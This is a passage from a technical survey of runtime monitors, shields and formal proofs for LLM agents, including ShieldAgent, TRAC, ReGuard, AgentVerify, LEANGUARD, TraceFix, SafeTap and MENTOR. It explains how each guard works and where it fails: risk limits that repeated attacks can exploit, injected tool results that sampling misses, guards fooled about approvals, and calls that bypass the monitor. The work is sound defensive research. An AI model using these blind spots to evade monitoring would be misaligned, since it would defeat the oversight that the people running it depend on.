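ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, ICML 2025) also uses learned numbers, but they measure the importance of rules instead of the likelihood of events. It uses GPT-4o to extract policies from documents such as the EU AI Act and a company handbook, translate them into LTL rules, split vague rules into more precise ones and merge duplicates. The system groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each rule from actions labelled safe or unsafe. This produces one "rule circuit" for each kind of action.

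A guard agent then judges another agent's actions in four steps:

1. It identifies the kind of action, such as deleting data, and retrieves the matching circuit.
2. It decides which facts in the rules are true by searching the history, putting yes-or-no questions to a small model, or calling a content-moderation service.
3. It writes and runs code that checks each rule against those facts.
4. It computes one probability for taking the action and another for not taking it, and calls the action safe if the difference is at least a threshold ε.

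For fixed facts, each probability is proportional to `exp(sum of the weights of the rules satisfied)`. Suppose a customer has asked the agent to delete a record, but nobody has approved it. Rule A, "delete only with approval", has weight 2. Rule B, "do what the customer asked", has weight 0.5. Deleting satisfies only B, and not deleting satisfies only A. The probability of deleting is e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^2), or 0.18, and the probability of not deleting is 0.82. The difference is −0.64, so with ε = 0 the guard labels the action unsafe.

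If the weights were swapped, the difference would be +0.64 and the guard would classify the deletion as safe, even though the third step had detected a violation of rule A. Chen and colleagues chose adjustable weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms.

The paper calls the third step "formal verification" and says it uses model-checking code. This step checks whether each rule holds for one recorded history, given facts that are largely other models' judgments. It does not examine every possible run, and the fourth step does not estimate what the agent will do next. In the payment example, ShieldAgent would have no basis for flagging the scheduling of an unapproved payment unless a rule linked scheduling to approval.

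### ShieldAgent's accuracy

The paper's own benchmark has 960 instructions and 3,110 unsafe trajectories from six web environments. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe trajectories by attacking a web agent through its memory or the pages it read, and human annotators reviewed the labels. In the table, "false alarms" means the false positive rate.

| Guard | Memory attacks: accuracy | Memory attacks: false alarms | Page attacks: accuracy | Page attacks: false alarms |
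|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3% | 7.6% | 75.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o asked about each rule | 82.0% | 18.1% | 81.6% | 15.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard | 81.4% | 14.3% | 84.8% | 10.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 91.7% | 4.0% |

The ShieldAgent abstract reports an average improvement of 11.3% over prior methods, while the results section gives 10.2% over the best baseline. In the table, ShieldAgent's average accuracy is about eight percentage points higher than GuardAgent's. ShieldAgent also took about half as long, at 31 to 34 seconds per sample.

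Accuracy on recorded trajectories is weak evidence of how well an agent will behave with the guard's help. In a live test, ShieldAgent checked each step and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software projects, where about half of the completed tasks still broke the policy. Compliance was highest on the maps site, at 80.5%.

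### Sampling the agent's next steps

A system can also forecast an agent's behaviour by running its language model a few steps ahead. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) does this with a family of algorithms called TRAC. A labeler, usually a language model, identifies the facts at each step, and TRAC rewrites the LTL rule by progression. The same program can audit an old log or monitor a live run.

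TRAC predicts violations by sampling several continuations from the agent's model, checking the rule on each and taking the fraction that break it as the estimated risk. If the agent reads an order before authentication in 6 of 20 continuations, the estimated risk is 30%. In the experiments, TRAC looked three steps ahead.

If the risk reaches a threshold, TRAC can intervene in one of three ways. It can generate five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can put the unmet part of the rule into the prompt in plain English. Or it can take the next action from a model that is told only to obey the rules and isn't asked to finish the task.

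The sampled steps contain new outputs from the model but no new input from its environment. In the payment example, TRAC could predict that the model is about to schedule the payment, but not that the bank will settle it. A game solver, by contrast, considers every event outside the enforcer's control and does not need to predict the model's calls.

A small sample can also miss a serious risk. If the model breaks a rule one time in five, the probability that five independent samples contain no violation is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

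Alamdari and colleagues tested the interventions in text-based simulations of package delivery, cooking and science tasks, with 40 runs for each method. The agents saw their rules at every step but sometimes broke them. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, though none of the three was best in all of them. Task rewards did not fall significantly, which is a more encouraging result than that of ProbGuard's "stop" setting, probably because all three interventions let the agent keep working.

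TRAC's verdicts are provably correct if every label is correct. The labellers were right at least 98% of the time on the science tasks, but only 77% to 79% on package delivery. The larger models were no better at labelling deliveries than the smaller ones.

To cope with wrong labels, the predictive version resets a rule after reporting it violated or satisfied. This lets the monitor count repeated violations of a prohibition such as `G ¬divert`, but it can cause false violation reports for `¬read W auth`. On the camera trace, the successful lookup at step 2 satisfies the rule, and the monitor resets it. If `auth` is true only at step 2, the monitor then reports the legitimate `read` at step 3 as a violation. To avoid this, the labeler has to keep `auth` true for the rest of the session.

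### Language models lose track of order

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with a simpler method, in which a language model acts as a judge and looks for violations given only the log and the rules. They used models from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. TRAC with a small model as its labeler matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct facts for each step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising them. TRAC had an advantage because its own algorithm, given perfect labels, produced the answer key.

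A second experiment avoided that problem by using artificial traces in which the facts were obvious. A model had to say whether event A occurred and event B occurred later. The gap between them ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their answers eventually became nearly random. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule, but when the rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences, they too became less accurate as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell when there were more rules or more facts per step. Writing the rule in more precise English or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help.

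Newer models may do better, and a model that can run code could write its own checker. For now, the results support dividing the work as TRAC does, with a language model recognising events and a conventional program tracking their order.

### A learned safety value and a way to recover

Refusing an action can itself be dangerous, for example when a car is heading towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a guard called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It learns a safety value, which estimates whether the agent can still avoid failure, and a fallback policy, which chooses the replacement.

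They begin with a margin, the distance to failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and a negative margin means a crash. The safety value of a state is

`V = max over policies ( min over time ( margin ) )`

Suppose swerving would give margins of 4, 2, 1 and 3 metres, while driving straight on would give 4, 1 and −1. The smallest margins are 1 and −1. V is the larger of these, 1, so the state is safe. If V is negative, even the best driving from that state ends in a crash.

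Finding these states is a reachability problem, the same kind of problem that a solver answers exactly when it computes a winning region. Pandya and colleagues also work backwards from failure, but with numbers in place of sets. The value of an action is

`Q(action) = min( next margin, expected V of the next state )`

and V is the largest Q available. Their world has too many states to list, so they train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate Q from text descriptions of a simulated world. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error.

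The result has no worst-case proof, partly because the paper's main equation uses an expected value. If an action leads to a state with V = 1 in 99% of cases and V = −10 in the rest, the expected value is 0.89, so the action can count as safe. A solver would use the worst case, −10. The paper mentions a worst-case version in a footnote.

The equation used in training also discounts the future:

`Q = (1 − γ) × next margin + γ × min( next margin, best Q afterwards )`

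This makes the learning stable, but it can hide a distant failure. For example, suppose a car will have margins of 5, 5 and then −1 whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, the values computed backwards from the last step are −1, −0.4 and 0.14. The value at the first step is positive, so the car appears safe there even though the crash is unavoidable. The effect shrinks as γ approaches 1.

The model learns from a sample of situations, and nobody checks that its estimates satisfy the equation in all situations outside the sample. Even an exact solution would be correct only for the simulator.

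In the driving tests, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the simulator's exact state failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, failed in 59.4%. ReGuard's main weakness was that it overestimated its own fallback policy, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions from which that policy could not recover.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little because the classifier's warnings came too late. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback policy together, so it tends to intervene while the fallback can still work.

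The other tests are less conclusive. On a shopping site, ReGuard had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. It succeeded for seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama model succeeded for five. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. With both drivers, ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

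### When behaviour changes

A probability learned from old runs can become wrong without the monitor showing any sign of it. Suppose the manager in the payment example goes on holiday. Of the next 200 transitions from "Scheduled, unapproved", 180 stay in that state, 12 are approvals and 8 are early settlements. The true risk is now 40%, because 8 of the 20 transitions that leave the state are early settlements, but ProbGuard continues to report 10% until someone fits a new chain. A new model, a reworded prompt or ProbGuard's own interventions can also make the learned probability wrong, the last because the agent may behave differently after a warning.

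The PAC guarantee doesn't cover this, because the guarantee applies to the process that produced the logs. Wang and Sun also warn that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts. If the risk depends on something the facts leave out, such as how long a payment has been waiting, more runs will not correct the estimate. They list updating the chain during use as future work.

TRAC adapts better to a new model or prompt, because it samples the current model with its current context. But if an attacker hides an instruction in the next tool result, the sampled continuations will not include it.

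ReGuard depends less on the agent it protects, because its safety value describes what the fallback policy can do. Pandya and colleagues used the same guard with several Llama models without retraining it. Changes in the world are a greater problem, because ReGuard's estimates come from a simulator and a fixed definition of failure. Many office tasks have no reliable simulator.

An attacker can look for cases missing from the data. The attacks in ShieldAgent's benchmark target the web agent, not the guard, so they don't test whether a page could make the guard wrongly judge that an approval exists.

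Attackers can also exploit the risk limit. A monitor with a limit of 5% permits an attack that works one time in twenty, even if its risk estimate is exactly right. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A winning region doesn't allow this risk, because it depends on which events are possible, not on how often they occur. It fails only if the attacker finds an event the model omits or a fact the labeler gets wrong.

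## Proofs about the scaffold or the monitor

Unlike a risk limit, which always leaves an attacker some chance of success, a proof leaves none within its scope. The proofs published so far concern the software around the language model, not the model. Some cover the scaffold that runs the model's calls, some cover a protocol that several agents are meant to follow, and some cover the monitor that admits or refuses each call. Their value depends on how closely the scaffold, protocol or monitor in the proof matches the software that runs.

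### Letting the model choose anything

A proof about the scaffold does not need to predict what the language model will do. The usual method represents the scaffold as a finite-state machine. At each point where the language model chooses, the machine has a transition for every output the scaffold accepts. A model checker then tests every path through the machine against a rule. Any run of a language model, even a hijacked one, follows one of these paths, so if no path breaks the rule, no language model can break it through that scaffold. *AgentVerify*, a preprint Eric Fang posted in April 2026, proposes this method for agents.

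In the payment example, if the machine also has an arrow for the bank's settlement, the checker finds the faulty path "schedule, settle" before any money moves. The checker only returns that path, so someone has to redesign the scaffold and check it again, whereas a solver would produce the enforcer.

The method works better for prohibitions than for obligations. If the model can take any action, it might never send a confirmation, so `F confirm` fails unless the scaffold sends one itself.

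### LTL or CTL

All 23 rule templates in the AgentVerify preprint are in LTL, with added time limits and an operator for "at the previous step". The preprint mentions CTL\*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL, only as a possible improvement. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) also describes AgentVerify as using LTL, but Dantas and colleagues put it in a category of tools that check "LTL/CTL" properties.

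CTL describes the tree of possible runs, so it can state that some path exists. The formula `AG EF finished` means that from every reachable state some path leads to a finish, which is the nonblocking condition. LTL cannot express this, because an LTL formula applies to each path separately. LTL is the better fit for a scaffold with an unpredictable model inside, because a rule that holds on every path holds for any real model, while the real model may never take a particular path that exists in the graph.

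Six of the templates concern memory, seven concern tool calls, five concern requests to outside tools and skills, and five concern people. Some do not match their descriptions. One is

`¬F(delete ∧ F email)`

which forbids any email after any deletion. In the preprint's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary, and AgentVerify reports a violation because no human approved the email in between. The formula does not mention approval, so an approved email would break it too. Another template requires a human to confirm each critical action within k steps *after* the action. An agent could send the money first and still satisfy it.

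### What AgentVerify checked

The state machine for the 15-tool test agent has about 120 states. Code added to LangChain, the agent's framework, records real events, and a hand-written function maps each event to a state. Fang lists this manual step as a limitation. The preprint gives no procedure for deriving the possible transitions from the scaffold's code, so the machine could be missing a path that exists in the code.

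In the experiments, an agent based on GPT-4-turbo ran first, and AgentVerify then checked the recorded trace as a single path, not every possible path. The experiments therefore tested monitoring after execution, although Dantas and colleagues classify AgentVerify as verifying before execution.

The benchmark has 15 scenarios with a violation, each paired with a safe version. Human annotators labelled six of the violations as catastrophic.

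| Method | Violations caught | Catastrophic violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerify on the finished trace | 86.7% | 100% |
| Conditions checked before and after each action | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Hand-coded rules without LTL | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AgentVerify, one component at a time | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Small trained classifier | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| AgentVerify's live monitor | 6.7% | 0% |

The first two rows correspond to detecting 13 and 12 of the 15 violations, so AgentVerify leads a method with no temporal logic by a single scenario. The preprint reports that the difference is not statistically significant. It attributes the live monitor's failure to violations that span more steps than the monitor's time limits allow. That cannot fully explain the failure, because the monitor also did badly on the easier scenarios, whose violations take a single step. Dantas and colleagues rate the study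 at high risk of bias.

### Proofs closer to real scaffolds

AgentProof, another checker in Dantas and colleagues' survey, extracts its model, a graph of the workflow, from agent software built with any of four common frameworks, and compiles temporal rules to automata. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes takes less than a second. The method works only when a developer has fixed the workflow in advance, but most agents decide their next step as they go.

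Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a result that does cover every choice the model could make. Their target is PocketFlow, a small agent framework, and their tool is Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. In the proof, the language model is a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type `Action`. The argument has three steps:

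1. In a simplified model of the framework, every step obeys the safety policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the simplified model that has the same action and a corresponding outside effect. If the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.
3. By induction, every run of the detailed model has a matching run in the simplified model, and therefore obeys the policy.

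Another proof links the detailed model to executable Dafny code, which the compiler turns into Python. A group of language-model agents wrote the models and proofs from PocketFlow's source, and Dafny rejects any incorrect proof they write. It would still accept a trivially true policy, so Moon and Varshney added tests to reject such policies.

The result holds only if the agent affects the outside world solely through the typed actions. A bug in Python or the operating system could let it bypass them. The policy can refer to an action, its arguments and the system's state, but not to whether the agent's text is true.

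### A deadlock among seven agents

When several agents work at once, the group can get stuck even if each agent behaves correctly. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to find such cases. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the channels for messages, and the resources that only one agent may use at a time, each guarded by a lock. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that translates into the specification language TLA+. Where an agent must decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the code contains both options. TLA+'s model checker, TLC, explores every combination of decisions and every order in which the agents' steps could interleave. If it finds a fault, it returns the sequence of steps that led to it, and Claude revises the code.

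TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never all get stuck, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. It does not check that the work ever finishes, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft.

One task has four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor writing a survey paper. The first version of the protocol failed after 97 steps:

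1. The analyst answers one request from each researcher and then stops.
2. The reviewer tells researcher D to revise, and D sends the analyst a new request.
3. D waits for figures that the analyst will never send.
4. The reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

The analyst's code counted requests and stopped at a fixed number. In the repaired version, the analyst accepts requests in any order and keeps a flag for each researcher, so it stops only when all four have finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, which required a second repair. TLC then explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

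All 48 test tasks eventually passed, 30 of them on the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. Twenty of the 29 repairs dealt with deadlocks. The nine tasks that used locks but no messages all passed on the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known way to avoid deadlock. No final check took longer than a minute.

These results hold within limits, such as a default maximum of three waiting messages per channel. Xia and colleagues reran five of the hardest tasks with limits of three, five and seven. Four passed each time, but a manufacturing task timed out at every limit, including the default. It presumably passed originally with a smaller limit or a simplified model, which Xia and colleagues say some hard tasks needed. They add that simplifying the retries can remove behaviour the task was meant to have.

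### From the protocol to the agents

TraceFix copies each agent's PlusCal code from the checked protocol into that agent's prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels or with undeclared labels, and real locks prevent two agents from using a resource at once. But nothing forces an agent to follow the protocol's steps in order, so it can recreate a deadlock that the checked protocol excludes.

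Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the 48 tasks with GPT-5-mini. The mediator in the table is a program that performs all lock and message operations for the agents.

| Method | All objectives met | Deadlock or endless loop |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompt, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

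The mediator came closest to enforcing the checked protocol and had the fewest deadlocks. But it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it often left the last objectives unfinished. The looser monitor let agents work around such failures but had more deadlocks.

A second experiment tests the effect of the model checking separately. On 15 tasks run with the same monitor, protocols that had failed TLC's check led to deadlocks or endless loops in 31.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for those that had passed. The difference was largest when the experimenters made tools fail on purpose. In one of these tasks, the unrepaired protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let a test runner hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of its nine runs deadlocked, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault. The repaired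 version still met more objectives when tools failed.

### A monitor with a proof

A monitor's code can differ from the definition it is supposed to implement. ContrAgent's software, for example, may detect a violation later than its definitions require. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) rule out such mismatches in *LEANGUARD* with Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof. They wrote both the monitor and its rules in Lean.

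LEANGUARD admits a proposed call only if

- at least one *permit* covers it,
- it meets every *requirement* that applies,
- no *forbid* applies, and
- no rule produces an error, for instance because a piece of data is missing.

Rules can refer to the past. The authentication rule from the camera example would require `ONCE auth` to hold for `get_order_details`, meaning that a lookup succeeded at some earlier step. `PREVIOUS` refers to the last relevant event, and `SINCE` means that a condition has held since some earlier event.

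Sankar and colleagues define these operators independently of the code by reading the history backwards, from the newest event to the oldest. "A lookup succeeded earlier" then becomes "a lookup eventually succeeds", so `ONCE` becomes `F`. Similarly, `PREVIOUS` becomes the strong "next" and `SINCE` becomes `U`. They prove that LEANGUARD's decision matches this definition for every policy and history. Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so nothing is proved during a run.

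The theorem is about the monitor and does not show that the agent behaves well or that the rules are right. If an engineer writes a wrong rule, LEANGUARD enforces it exactly as written. The theorem also assumes that the monitor reads the true state of the database and that every important call passes through the monitor. The rules cannot refer to future events, so they can forbid a call but cannot express an obligation such as `F confirm`.

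The proof also doesn't cover whether a customer actually consented. In Agent-C's tests, the model itself recorded that the customer had agreed. LEANGUARD is instead designed for a trusted confirmation screen, where each confirmation lets the agent carry out one exact action once. But in LEANGUARD's experiments, another language model stood in for the screen and sometimes gave incorrect confirmations.

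### Repairing a refused call

When LEANGUARD refuses a call, it can tell the model which rule failed and suggest what to do. Lean can also search for a similar call that the rules allow. Whoever writes the policy defines a finite list of possible edits and states which ones preserve the user's intent. For example, if an account has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget, a request to spend 70 could become a request for 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The search returns an edit only with a proof that the policy allows it.

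Sankar and colleagues tested the search on recorded refusals, so no agent received a repair. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 came from a bad argument value, the kind an edit can fix. The search repaired 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the edited call is allowed, but whether the customer would want it depends on how the author defined intent. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded.

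### LEANGUARD on two benchmarks

The first benchmark was τ²-bench, run with 278 tasks and five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed data, in about 2% of runs. With LEANGUARD they made none. This follows from the design, and Agent-C also reached 100% conformance without such a proof. A benchmark therefore cannot show the proof's benefit, which is that it covers histories no test has tried.

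When LEANGUARD refused calls without an explanation, task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it explained its refusals, completion was 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded rate could be due to chance. Most of the loss was in retail. Part of it may come from a rule on modifying orders that is stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. An injection is "direct" if it is in the user's message and "indirect" if it is in something else the agent reads. The sessions were read-only, meaning the agents had no authority to change anything.

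| DTap result | No guard | LEANGUARD with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecom only: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The fall in ordinary tasks completed comes mostly from the read-only setting, because a booking or a trade requires changing data. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the complete protection in some domains as an upper bound. Telecom is the fairest test, since its ordinary tasks rarely change data. LEANGUARD admitted no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false statement about a bill.

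### Three kinds of universal claim

Each of these methods can support a claim that begins with "every", but the claims cover different things.

| Work | Proved or checked object | What the claim covers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerify, as designed | a hand-written model of a scaffold | every output the model allows | the mapping from events to states |
| AgentVerify, as tested | one recorded trace | that trace only | the same mapping |
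| Moon and Varshney | Dafny code for PocketFlow | every typed action | no outside effect bypassing the actions |
| TraceFix | a PlusCal protocol | every decision and order of steps, within limits | agents following their prompts |
| LEANGUARD | the monitor's decision procedure | every policy and history | correct rules and data, and no call bypassing the monitor |

None of these works computes a winning region or tests whether a suitable enforcer exists. However, if a scaffold passes a model check and the model includes every uncontrollable event, then a suitable enforcer does exist, because the scaffold itself enforces the rule. If the scaffold fails, an enforcer may still exist, because a different scaffold might pass.

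TraceFix comes closest to building a controller, since it keeps proposing protocols until one passes, but it cannot determine that no protocol can pass. Suppose it had to meet the payment rule when a standing order has already scheduled the payment, a case in which no safe enforcer exists. TLC would return a new counterexample each time, and Claude would keep trying to repair the protocol. LEANGUARD's theorem would still hold, since it covers only the calls that the monitor admits, and the payment's settlement is not such a call.

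## Shields computed by solving a game: SafeTap and MENTOR

Two systems published in 2026 compute an enforcer for a language model by solving a game, rather than checking existing software. SafeTap protects a simulated four-legged robot, and MENTOR protects agents that follow office manuals. Both describe a game between the agent and its environment, but only SafeTap explicitly states that the environment is an adversary. It takes some work to determine whether this is also true in MENTOR, and the value of MENTOR's refusals depends on the answer.

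### A robot's command in 17 bits

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, build on *SayTap* (2023), in which a language model describes a gait by the pattern of feet on the ground and a separate controller moves the joints. In SafeTap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an English command into a bitvector, a fixed-length string of bits:

| Number of bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | feet on the ground now |
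| 4 | feet on the ground next |
| 2 | gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop |
| 4 | speed, from 0 to 15 |
| 3 | turn left or right, crouch, jump (one bit each) |

In a trot, diagonal pairs of feet touch the ground together, so the first eight bits could be 1001 followed by 0110. Another 20 bits describe the environment: the terrain, the slope, the nearest obstacle, the wind, the battery and whether something has disturbed the robot.

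The rules are in LTL, with comparisons between these values in place of simple facts. Two of them are

`G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)`

`G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)`

At each step of the game, the environment chooses its 20 bits, and the robot then chooses its 17 in response. The environment is "adversarial but bounded", so it can choose any values that fit in its bits. For example, it can make flat ground slippery from one step to the next.

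### Solving a game that contains numbers

SafeTap avoids listing all of the roughly 137 billion combinations of the 37 bits by using a method from *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024). LTL modulo theories is LTL whose basic facts are statements about values, such as `speed ≤ 3`. The method replaces each of these statements with a true-or-false variable, then adds a formula that records which combinations of the variables the controller can bring about for each kind of input. An ordinary solver can handle the resulting rule, which is realizable exactly when the original is.

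Rodríguez and colleagues give a small example in which the environment picks a number x at each step and the system answers with a number y:

- If x is below 10, the *next* y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, the *current* y must be at most x.

The system can always win by answering 10. Suppose the environment plays 5 and then 10, and an untrusted program answers the 10 with 11. The first rule now requires a number above 9, and the second requires at most 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both rules.

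If the first rule said "above 10" instead, no shield could exist, because after 5 and then 10, the answer would have to be both above 10 and at most 10. A solver reports this before anyone uses the system.

SafeTap's shield is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that outputs an action at each step. It has states Q and a start state q₀. For a current state q, a proposed action a and an environment reading e, δ(q, a, e) is the next state and λ(q, a, e) is the action to run. The state stores the history that the rules depend on, such as whether the robot has been slipping for several steps.

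One control cycle has four steps:

1. The sensors report the environment's 20 bits.
2. A human, or a second language model acting as planner, gives a command such as "gallop forward quickly".
3. The translation model turns the command into a 17-bit action.
4. If the action leads to a safe state, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield computes a replacement. The robot runs the result, and the shield updates its state.

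If the ground is slippery and the translated action has speed 12, the shield substitutes an action with a speed of 3 or less. A third language model can then explain the change to the user or the planner.

### What the robot gains from the game

Following the printed safety rules takes little foresight. Each rule restricts the robot's own action, and the robot sees the environment's reading before it acts. A slow walk without jumping satisfies every rule in every situation, so a simple checker could enforce the same rules by substituting that walk for any forbidden action. The solver also proves that a permitted action always exists, which becomes more useful as the list of rules grows and conflicts become harder to spot.

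The rules also limit commands rather than physical outcomes. The model has no equation linking the robot's speed to its distance from an obstacle, so it cannot be used to show that the robot will stop in time.

Another listed rule requires the robot to eventually adopt a walking gait after a disturbance. The four-step cycle does not guarantee this, because the shield intervenes only when an action leads to an unsafe state, and postponing the walk never does. The solver's own controller would eventually make the robot walk, but SafeTap uses its output only for corrections.

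### SafeTap in simulation

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four kinds of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. The terrain, slope, obstacles and disturbances changed at random.

| Source of commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 495 | 0 |
| Planner model | 560 | 0 |
| Planner model that reads explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

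A correct shield should produce zeros. The last row is more informative because it shows that explanations reduced the planner's unsafe proposals but did not make the planner safe by itself. In longer runs, explanations cut repeated unsafe proposals by 59%.

Another test used commands barely related to walking, such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield again prevented every violation, while the robot's average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield intervened at an average rate of 7.05%, which Rodríguez and Sánchez call only marginally higher than for ordinary commands. But in their planner experiment, they report 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps, or 0.05%. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how often the shield changes what the robot does.

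The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average, which is plausible for a table lookup and a few bit operations and well within the 20 milliseconds available. But the reported 3.58 milliseconds for translation is implausibly short for a live call to a model as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the timings don't show that the whole loop could run at 50 steps per second. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that synthesis remains tractable because the bitvectors are short, but they give no synthesis times, so it is unclear how well the method scales to larger rule sets. Work on a physical robot is under way.

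### A travel manual becomes a game

An office agent's environment consists mainly of tool results. *MENTOR*, released in October 2026, illustrates its method with a manual for booking business trips. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Claude Opus 5 translates the manual in a loop with three roles. A translator writes the rules, and an evaluator invents test traces and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program finds the traces on which the rules and labels disagree. The translator then revises the rules or contests the label, and an orchestrator settles disputes by consulting the manual. The loop stops when the rules and labels agree or when it reaches a limit. The MENTOR paper states that agreement does not prove the rules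 correct.

For a given route, the temporal rules include

`¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance`

`G(distance_small → G ¬book_flight)`

`F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed)`

The names here are slightly simplified. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The business-class rule restricts an argument of the call, and MENTOR checks it with the Z3 solver instead of LTL.

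The temporal rules become a graph in which the agent chooses a call and the environment then chooses its result. At each of the agent's states, MENTOR marks some calls as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning that they help to fulfil an open obligation. The three rules above give these marks:

| State | `check_distance` | `book_train` | `book_flight` | `done` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | progressing | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
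| Under 500 km | allowed | progressing | unsafe | unsafe |
| 500 km or more | allowed | progressing | progressing | unsafe |

`done` is the call that ends the session. It is unsafe until a booking succeeds, and then it becomes progressing.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance.
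2. The agent tries to book a flight, and MENTOR blocks that too.
3. The agent checks the distance. The tool returns 700 km, and the game moves to "500 km or more".
4. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. The graph marks flight bookings as progressing, but the argument check fails. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy class.
5. The agent books the economy flight, the tool confirms it, and the agent may finish.

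The fourth step shows that the graph covers tools but not their arguments, so it can fail to show a dead end. If the trains and economy seats are sold out and the user has no urgent reason, no booking can both obey the manual and succeed. The graph would still mark booking as progressing and `done` as unsafe, unless the translated rules explicitly waived the obligation.

### Strategy templates

The marks come from a strategy template, a data structure that describes many winning strategies at once. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, build templates from three kinds of condition. Unsafe moves lead out of the winning region, and the player must never take them. The player may take co-live moves only finitely many times. A live group is a set of moves, and if the game returns to their starting points infinitely often, the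 player must take at least one of them infinitely often.

For example, suppose a player at state *a* can move to *b*, *c* or *d*, and the goal is to visit *c* or *d* again and again. From *b*, the opponent can send the game back to *a*. The template puts the moves to *c* and *d* in a live group. The player may move to *b* any number of times, as long as it also keeps moving to *c* or *d*. If the move to *d* becomes unavailable, the player can use *c* without solving the game again.

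For pure safety rules, the template is maximally permissive. For the wider class of rules, the algorithm can miss a solution that exists, but it found the whole winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games that Anand and colleagues tried.

### Who is the opponent?

MENTOR's overview defines a call as safe if "a compliant complete trace" still exists after it. This condition is weaker than requiring a winning strategy against the environment, because the trace may depend on the tools returning helpful results. But the paper also describes a standard two-player game and cites template methods that handle hostile and random environments. Its appendix does not specify which kind of environment MENTOR uses.

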